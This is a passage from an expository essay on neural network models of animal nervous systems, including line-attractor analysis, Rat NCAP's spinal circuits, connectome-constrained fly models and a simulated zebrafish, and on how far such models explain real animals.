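where τ is the time constant of a single neuron, J contains the connections, u is the input and b determines how it enters the circuit. Without connections, the activity leaks away within a few multiples of τ. In a line attractor, the connections return exactly as much activity as leaks away from one particular pattern, so this pattern keeps a running total. In a feedforward chain no pattern sustains itself. Each pattern passes its activity on to the next, like people passing buckets along a line, and the memory lasts only as long as the chain.

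The eigenvalues of J distinguish these designs. A pattern with a real eigenvalue λ below 1 fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), which is 100τ when λ is 0.99 and τ when λ is 0. A line attractor has one eigenvalue at or very near 1, while all the eigenvalues of the chain are 0.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well. The researchers then calculated log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the model's two longest time constants. Earlier studies had taken a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, meaning that the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The chain has no such slow pattern, but five variables are too few to form a long chain, so the model could reproduce the chain's long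 memory only by including one.

Qian and colleagues show that, for linear circuits driven by random noise, a long enough recording of every neuron recovers the true dynamics. Full access to a controller therefore removes this problem, but it remains for the rat because electrodes reach only a small share of the neurons involved.

A wiring diagram helps, but isn't always enough to predict a network's activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of how far a connectome determines that activity. They train a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that stands for the real nervous system. The two have the same connections, but the student starts without the teacher's neuron and synapse properties, because a connectome doesn't supply them.

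The connectome alone often did not determine how a network would perform a given task. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to the summary of a talk in the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024). The number of neurons needed presumably depends on which ones are recorded, since the theory presented in the talk can also rank neurons by how useful recordings from them would be.

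A small example shows why a few recordings can be so informative. Suppose two neurons receive the same input and multiply it by unknown gains a and b. Both excite a third neuron through connections whose strength, 1, is known from the connectome, and the third neuron's activity is 6 times the input. Then a + b = 6, which has many solutions. If a recording shows that a is 2, b must be 4, even though the second neuron was not recorded. Without the connectome, the connection strengths v and w would also be unknown. The equation would be va + wb = 6, and measuring a would not determine b.

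*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* provides another check by testing models of the cortex on trials in which experimenters used light to switch chosen types of neuron on or off. The models had trained only on trials without this interference. Standard recurrent networks predicted the disturbed trials poorly, even when they fit normal trials best. A network with realistic connections between cell types did better, which makes sense because the light acted on particular cell types.

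Lueckmann and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated zebrafish. They pushed their models into a saturated state and watched the activity recover. The model trained without a list of connections produced oscillations that the true circuit doesn't have, while the model trained with the list followed the true recovery closely.

Models can also be similar to one another without being correct. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) describes models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron that follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic account of the nerve impulse. Adding more current branches made the fitted descriptions vary less, but this didn't show that they had captured the neuron's true dynamics.

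### When a model explains its target

If a controller's activity matches a rat's very closely but none of its units corresponds to any particular neuron, it is not obvious whether the controller explains how the rat moves.

The philosophers Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the real mechanism. The dependencies between variables must also correspond to causal relations between those parts, though the model may leave out details.

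In one of Kaplan and Craver's examples, people wag their two index fingers in one coordination pattern, gradually speed up, and switch abruptly to another pattern. A short equation predicts the switch, but Kaplan and Craver deny that it explains it, because the equation's main variable is the relative timing of the fingers. That timing is part of the behaviour, and nothing in the equation represents whatever in the nervous system produces it.

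By this standard, a trained controller explains little about a rat until someone works out what its parts correspond to. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* similarly criticises standard networks because their mechanisms are "difficult to relate to experimentally identified neural circuits".

Cao and Yamins (2024), in the two-part *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept that a model must map onto a mechanism but argue that neural networks can do so at a suitable level of abstraction. The description must still be detailed enough to run and generate the behaviour. The mapping from model to brain should follow the same principles that neuroscientists use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Neurons in two rats generally don't match exactly, yet neuroscientists readily say that the rats share a mechanism, so it would be strange to demand a closer match from a model.

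This standard seems right to me for many purposes, but it leaves the choice of mapping open. The original and rotated networks above have the same mechanism if the mapping may mix units, but different mechanisms if it must pair them one to one. Predicting the effect of silencing one cell type requires the one-to-one mapping, while finding out which signals a region carries may not. A mapping can also be too permissive to be useful, as when canonical correlations placed trained networks closer to untrained ones than to other trained ones.

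The rat recordings would allow a practical version of this test. Researchers could measure how well one rat's neurons match another's during similar behaviour, then check whether the controller matches a rat's neurons equally well.

Cao and Yamins also give a reason to expect a match. Their contravariance principle, as Huang and colleagues explain it, is that fewer models can perform a harder task, so a network and a brain that both perform one are more likely to do it in the same way. The experiments on 3,400 networks support the principle for activity over time but go against it for weights. The principle therefore gives some reason to expect a controller and a rat to share dynamics, but no reason to expect the same wiring. It also assumes that the controller and the rat have the same task, but a controller that follows five-second recordings has a much narrower task than a rat, which has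 to find food and avoid falling.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than the model's opacity. A network that classifies skin lesions can aid understanding even if nobody can follow its workings, because medical research already connects the appearance of a lesion with disease.

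Virtual animals have the opposite problem, because we can inspect the model but its link to the animal is uncertain. I think Sullivan's point is more useful here than either account of mapping, because degeneracy makes it fairly clear which evidence would help. Another hour of accurately imitated film would add little, since many mechanisms could produce the same imitation, but muscle recordings and responses to disturbances would add more because different mechanisms predict different results.

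A prediction shared by many models could also strengthen the link, as the weak synapse in the lobster circuits did. Researchers could train many rat controllers, including some pushed towards unusual solutions during training, and look in real rats for whatever all the controllers shared.

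## Controllers built from identified neurons, and their predictions

Some researchers build controllers from cell types that biologists have already identified, or from a whole connectome. They connect the model's units in the same way as the real neurons, then fill in the values that nobody has measured. Each unit therefore represents known cells before training begins. If silencing a unit changes the simulated gait, an experimenter can try silencing the same cells in an animal. This isn't possible with an ordinary controller, because its units don't correspond to particular neurons.

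Such a model may match an animal because it was built using the same data, or because its makers knew the result and designed the model with it in mind. A match is much stronger evidence when the model predicted the result before anyone did the experiment.

### A rat's spinal circuits in a simulated body

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* presents Rat NCAP, a controller modelled on circuits in the mammalian spinal cord. The controller has four modules and drives 31 of the 38 actuated degrees of freedom in a revised version of the virtual rodent's body.

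**Rhythm generation.** Each leg has a flexor unit and an extensor unit that inhibit each other, a pair that biologists call half-centres. While the flexor unit is active, the leg swings forward and the extensor unit stays quiet. The flexor unit becomes less excitable as it fires, so its burst ends on its own. The extensor unit then takes over, and the leg pushes against the ground until the flexor unit has recovered. Other units, named after real classes of spinal neuron, link the legs. V0d and V0v cells keep the left and right legs alternating, while V3 cells make them move together.

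The brainstem command is a single number from 0 to 1 that sets the speed. Raising it makes the rhythm faster and stronger and changes the activity of the cells that link the legs. The gait shifts from a walk to a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, and then to a bound, in which the left and right legs move together.

**Afferent feedback.** Signals from the joints and paws can reset the rhythm, or trigger reflexes without affecting it.

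The **pattern formation** module turns the rhythm into commands for the joints. It makes early and late copies of each half-centre's signal so that the hip and ankle can move at different times.

The researchers tried four ways of turning these commands into forces. The best imitates a pair of opposing muscles with two springs:

τ = aₑkₑ(qₑ − q) + a_f k_f(q_f − q).

Here τ is the torque, q the joint's angle, and a the activation of the extensor (e) or flexor (f), from 0 to 1. Each spring has a stiffness k and pulls the joint towards its own angle, qₑ or q_f. If the springs are equally stiff and pull towards Q and −Q, the joint comes to rest at

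Q(aₑ − a_f)/(aₑ + a_f).

Activations of 0.4 and 0.4 give the same resting angle as 0.8 and 0.8, but the second pair makes the joint twice as stiff, so the circuit can control posture and stiffness together. The circuit did worst when it had to command torques directly.

The researchers set the 35 values in the first two modules by hand and froze them. A random search then adjusted about 2,200 values in the other two. The controller earned rewards for staying upright and matching a target speed, or for holding a pose when the target speed was zero. Training used no recordings of rats. Generic networks with about 50 times as many parameters earned similar or lower rewards, except for one that did slightly better when the commands set joint positions. But the generic networks moved unnaturally and kept stepping when they should have stood still.

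Rat NCAP's natural gaits come partly from hand-tuned values. Its makers adjusted the rhythm generator until a rising command produced standing, walking, trotting and bounding in that order. They also gave the trained modules starting values that produced sensible movements, such as flexing the knee to lift a foot. The gaits are still a useful result, because a circuit that produces the right rhythm in isolation could easily fail when it has to hold up a body.

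The simulated rat matches real rats in some details that the reward didn't specify. As it speeds up, its feet spend less time on the ground while the swing takes about as long, and the forces under its feet follow a realistic course. But its steps are too long at intermediate speeds, and its knees and elbows bend too little during the swing. According to the paper's abstract, the activity of the model's cell types is also consistent with experimental data, but the detailed comparison is with another simulation, whose makers had checked it against experiments.

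### Silencing cells that have names

In mice, removing V0v neurons eliminates the trot. Removing V0d neurons as well leaves the bound as the only coordinated gait. In simulation, Rat NCAP normally trots at 0.4 metres a second, but it also bounded at that speed when the output of both cell types was set to zero, probably because nothing then opposed the V3 cells, which synchronise left and right.

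This reproduces a known result. The mouse experiments date from 2015, and the spinal model that Rat NCAP takes its wiring from was published in 2017. Rat NCAP's makers describe their test as a check that effects already present in the circuit without a body persist when the circuit drives a body. The effects persisted, although the feedback and pattern-formation modules had never trained with the cells silenced.

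The intermediate values of k gave a new prediction. As the cells' output fell, the trot persisted down to about 35% of normal output and had given way to the bound by about 10%. The researchers suggest testing this in animals by partly reducing the cells' number, excitability or synaptic strength, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

The switch may look more abrupt than it is because of how the researchers classified gaits. They counted a step as part of a trot or a bound if the timing of the legs was within a quarter of a cycle of the ideal pattern. The left and right legs are half a cycle apart in an ideal trot and move together in an ideal bound, so even if the gap between them shrank smoothly, the label would change suddenly at a quarter of a cycle. A graph of the gap would show whether the rat's gait changes abruptly.

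Silencing two groups of V3 cells left the trot intact at 0.4 metres a second. That isn't surprising, because V3 activity in the model rises mainly at higher speeds. Silencing the same cells during a bound would be a harder test of what they do.

Experiments don't determine the strengths of the connections in the rhythm generator, so the researchers also varied them at random. The trot remained the most common gait even when the typical change was 50%. They concede that the circuit's parameters are underconstrained and that training finds "plausible rather than unique solutions" for the other modules. Building the controller from identified neurons therefore doesn't remove the degeneracy described earlier, but it makes the remaining uncertainty easier to study because experimenters know which cells to measure.

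### Predicting what neurons in a fly's eye respond to

Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's wiring far more completely than the rat's. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly brain that detects visual motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. It doesn't control a body, but it is a good test of how much researchers can learn about individual neurons from a connectome.

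The strength of a connection in the model is

w = s · α · n,

where n is the number of synapses in the connectome, s is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and α is the strength of one synapse. All connections between the same two cell types share the same α, so ten synapses are always twice as strong as five. Neurons of one type also share a time constant and a resting voltage. Together with the repetitive layout of the fly's eye, this leaves only 734 values to train.

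Lappalainen and colleagues trained these values on video, without recordings of neural activity, so that the network could estimate how the image moved. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ones with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction of the ten best versions was right about this preference for all 32 cell types in which it was known.

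Much of that success comes from the connectome alone. Versions with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters also predicted these preferences well. They predicted neurons' preferred directions of motion poorly, so that required training on the motion task. Training without the detailed wiring wasn't enough either.

Versions that performed the task well did not always use the correct mechanism. The 50 versions fell into three groups according to how they used a cell type called T4c, which in real flies responds to upward motion.

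| Preference of T4c cells in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The correct group had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below that of the group with the opposite preference. Knowing the real preference of T4c is much more informative than comparing errors. Versions that got T4c right also got two of its input types right, so measuring one cell type was enough to choose the correct settings for the others.

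Lappalainen and colleagues also used artificial networks to test when this approach should work. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and treated it as the animal, then gave a second network only the first one's wiring and task. When each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, the correlation between the two networks' responses was typically 0.85. At 80%, it was only 0.38. When the second network was also given noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every connection density tested. Real nervous systems are sparsely connected, which helps to explain why the fly model did so well.

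The model also makes new predictions, for example that five cell types, including TmY3 and TmY18, may respond to moving bright edges. The study didn't test these predictions in flies, so its evidence is the model's close agreement with results that biologists already had but that weren't used in training.

### A whole fly brain as a controller

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the connectome of an entire fly brain to move a body. In their controller, FlyGM, each neuron holds a list of 32 numbers. At each step, a neuron receives the sum of its partners' numbers, weighted by synapse counts, and updates its own numbers with a small network that all neurons share. Each neuron also has trainable values for its individual properties.

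FlyGM first learned to copy an ordinary neural network that had learned by imitating real flies. Reinforcement learning then improved it. FlyGM can start walking, walk straight, turn and, after separate training, fly.

To test whether the fly's wiring helped, Jin and colleagues trained three other networks the same way. One kept the number of connections into and out of each neuron but shuffled which neurons they joined. Another connected neurons at random, and the third was a standard layered network with more parameters than FlyGM. The researchers then measured how many degrees the simulated fly's orientation was from the target.

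| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The digital sphinx lacked this kind of control. The shuffled network still steers fairly well, so a working controller doesn't need the fly's particular wiring, but the wiring clearly made this task easier to learn. The result concerns learning more than capability, because FlyGM copied a network with almost the same design as the layered network in the table, so a network of that design can evidently do the task.

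The paper's suggestion that the connectome suits a fly's body is harder to support, because shuffling also destroys general features, such as the symmetry between the two halves of the brain, that might help any controller. The connections between the brain and the body are also unrealistic. FlyGM compresses all the sensory signals into one short list and sends it to every sensory neuron, so a neuron from the eye also receives information about the knees. A trained decoder replaces the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs.

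FlyGM's treatment of glutamate, a chemical that some neurons release, is another sign that good control is weak evidence of biological accuracy. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, but it is inhibitory in the model of the fly's nerve cord described next. A connection of ten glutamate synapses would be +10 under the first rule and −10 under the second. FlyGM's walking doesn't show which rule is right, because a version without synapse counts or signs also beat all three alternatives. Jin and colleagues found that different classes of neuron responded differently as the simulated fly changed speed or turned, which they consider consistent with recordings from real flies. They didn't test any prediction in an animal.

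### Finding a walking rhythm in the nerve cord

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) used an untrained simulation to look for the fly's central pattern generator for walking, a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. The simulation covers 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs, with about 3.8 million synapses. The connectome doesn't supply four properties of each neuron, such as how easily it fires and how quickly it responds. The researchers repeatedly drew these 18,416 values at random from plausible ranges, rather than tuning them, and looked for results that held across the draws.

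They first switched on each of 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain, one at a time, and checked whether the leg motor neurons began to fire rhythmically. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm on average. Two types, DNg100 and DNb08, were among the best.

Biologists already knew that activating DNg100 makes even headless flies walk, but the simulation suggested that stronger activation would also speed up the rhythm. To test this, Pugliese and colleagues used light to activate DNg100 in seven headless flies on a floating ball. The flies stepped faster under medium and strong light than under weak light, although the difference between medium and strong light wasn't statistically significant.

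Nobody had investigated what DNb08 does, so this was a more demanding prediction. In ten headless flies, activating DNb08 made the front and middle legs move rhythmically. The movements looked more like an insect searching for a foothold than like walking, and they were more reliable when the legs weren't touching anything. The model correctly predicted that the movement would be rhythmic, but not its function.

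The researchers then looked for the source of the rhythm by removing neurons from the simulation one by one, putting a neuron back only if the rhythm stopped without it. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons between DNg100 and the motor neurons. Two of them, E1 and E2, are excitatory, and the third, I1, is inhibitory. DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1, which shuts off both E1 and E2. Once they fall silent, I1 loses its input and the cycle starts again.

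A simplified loop shows how this produces a rhythm. Suppose we keep only the connections from E1 to E2, from E2 to I1 and from I1 to E1, with strengths a, b and −c, and give every neuron the same time constant τ. Small changes x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the firing of E1, E2 and I1 then follow

τ · dx₁/dt = −x₁ − c·x₃

τ · dx₂/dt = −x₂ + a·x₁

τ · dx₃/dt = −x₃ + b·x₂.

A pattern that grows or shrinks as e^(λt) must satisfy (τλ + 1)³ = −abc. If abc is less than 8, every disturbance dies away. At 8, the loop oscillates steadily at a frequency of √3/(2πτ). Above 8, the oscillations grow until the neurons reach their limits. With a τ of 20 milliseconds, the frequency at the threshold is 13.8 cycles a second. Pugliese and colleagues calculated about 14 for their three-neuron circuit, and real flies take about 7 to 15 steps a second.

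The formula also shows that the frequency depends on τ, which the connectome doesn't contain. The realistic stepping rate therefore comes partly from the time constants the researchers chose, based in part on measurements of fly neurons. The formula doesn't include the strength of the signal from DNg100. In the simulations, too, stronger activation of DNg100 didn't speed up the rhythm of the three-neuron circuit, although it did speed up that of the full network. The short explanation therefore doesn't account for the prediction about stepping speed that the experiment confirmed.

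Silencing E1 or E2 in the full simulation abolished the rhythm. Silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons compensated, much as backup heads do in language models. The most direct test of the explanation would be to silence E1 or E2 in real flies, which should then lose the rhythm driven by DNg100. This will not be possible until geneticists can target those neurons specifically.

Later work supports part of the circuit. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* (2026) presents evidence from live flies that each leg has its own rhythm generator, and uses a connectome to propose which neurons might be involved. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), this second team identified five neurons. One of the five is in the three-neuron circuit, and two are in the larger circuit that Pugliese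 and colleagues found for DNb08. The overlap is encouraging but partial, and both teams relied on connectomes to identify the neurons. The second team also found connections that could make the left and right legs alternate, which they failed to do in the simulation.

The fly circuit, unlike the half-centres in Rat NCAP, has no pair of neurons that inhibit each other. Rune Berg, a neuroscientist who took part in neither fly study, told The Transmitter that this was "a bit surprising". The two models don't contradict each other, since rats and flies may produce rhythms differently. But Rat NCAP's makers built half-centres into their model. Pugliese and colleagues specified only the wiring, so they could have found half-centres if the simulated rhythm had depended on them.

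### Neurons predicted in a zebrafish

The simulated zebrafish larva simZFish, on which Lueckmann and colleagues tested their automated search, also led to a discovery in real animals. Liu, Loring and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial embodied circuits uncover neural architectures of vertebrate visuomotor behaviors*, built it to study the optomotor response. A larva that sees the riverbed slide past swims to hold its position against the current.

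The wiring came from experiments on the same behaviour. Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision equipped robotic fish reveal how the body shapes brain circuits* reports that researchers at Duke University filmed larvae and imaged activity across their brains while showing them moving patterns, then fitted a wiring diagram to the results. The modellers added what biologists knew about the retina and spinal cord, and put the circuit into a simulated body.

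The simulated fish could navigate upstream even in poor visibility. More importantly, the model predicted certain neurons in the brain, which the researchers then found in real fish (Neurobriefs, 2026). Because the model had named parts, experimenters knew what to look for. This prediction required less inference than predicting the function of DNb08 from wiring alone, since the model already incorporated images of the brain during this behaviour.

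The team also put the circuit into a swimming robot, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *Robotic fish unlocks secrets of the brain-body connection*. A robot can show that the circuit works in real water, where simulated physics might be wrong, but measurements of the fish are more useful for showing that a fish uses the same circuit. *Functional connectivity constrained simulations of visuomotor circuits in zebrafish* used live recordings to estimate how strongly some visual neurons influence neurons involved in swimming. Putting those values into the model improved its response to patterns moving at different speeds. The original model's connection strengths were therefore inaccurate, even though it had correctly predicted the existence of neurons.

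### Tested predictions and the range of behaviour

| Model | What went into it | Known results it reproduced | New predictions confirmed in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat NCAP | Spinal cell types, hand-tuned rhythm, rewards for speed | Gait changes with speed, loss of the trot without V0 cells | None |
| Fly visual system | Connectome, motion-detection task | Responses of neurons in 26 studies | None in the original study |
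| FlyGM | Brain connectome, a controller trained on real flies | Realistic leg coordination | None |
| Fly walking rhythm | Nerve-cord connectome, plausible neuron properties | Walking when DNg100 is active | Faster steps with stronger DNg100 activation, leg rhythm from DNb08 |
| Simulated zebrafish | Brain imaging, behaviour, anatomy | Holding position in a current | Neurons that the model implied |

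By the strictest standard, inspecting these models has yielded only a few confirmed discoveries about animals. The DNb08 result shows that a simulation can reveal what an unstudied cell type does. But both fly predictions came from switching on neurons in the full simulation and watching the result, which researchers can do without understanding why the rhythm appears. The three-neuron explanation for the rhythm has not yet been tested directly in flies.

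Imitation-trained controllers have produced a different kind of prediction. The virtual rat's activity predicted patterns across many real neurons, which is also a test against an animal, but it did not identify which cells to silence or what effect silencing them would have. Those predictions would first require mapping its units to cell types.

Generic controllers can produce a much wider range of behaviour than controllers built from identified neurons. The imitation-trained rat walks, rears and grooms, and has been run over hundreds of hours of recordings. Rat NCAP stands, walks, trots and bounds on flat or bumpy ground, but it can't turn, rear or groom. The zebrafish model focuses on a single visual behaviour, and the fly's walking-rhythm model has no body. FlyGM has the widest range of the five, but it depends on generic networks for its senses, commands and initial training.

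More biological detail can narrow the range of behaviors further. The Rat NCAP paper cites a mouse model with realistic muscles, reflexes and electrically detailed neurons that could trot at a fixed speed but had not yet changed speed or gait. Rat NCAP uses simpler neurons and muscles, partly to avoid this limitation. Adding circuits for turning or grooming may widen the range, but biologists must first understand those circuits well enough for them to be modeled.

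The two approaches can also help each other. The Rat NCAP paper proposes training an imitation controller on the same body, which was kept compatible with existing recordings of rats, and comparing the two controllers. If the imitation controller bent the knee as far as a real rat does, the body would allow the movement, and the stiff knee in Rat NCAP would have to come from its circuit or its simplified muscles. If the imitation controller failed too, the body would be the first thing to check.
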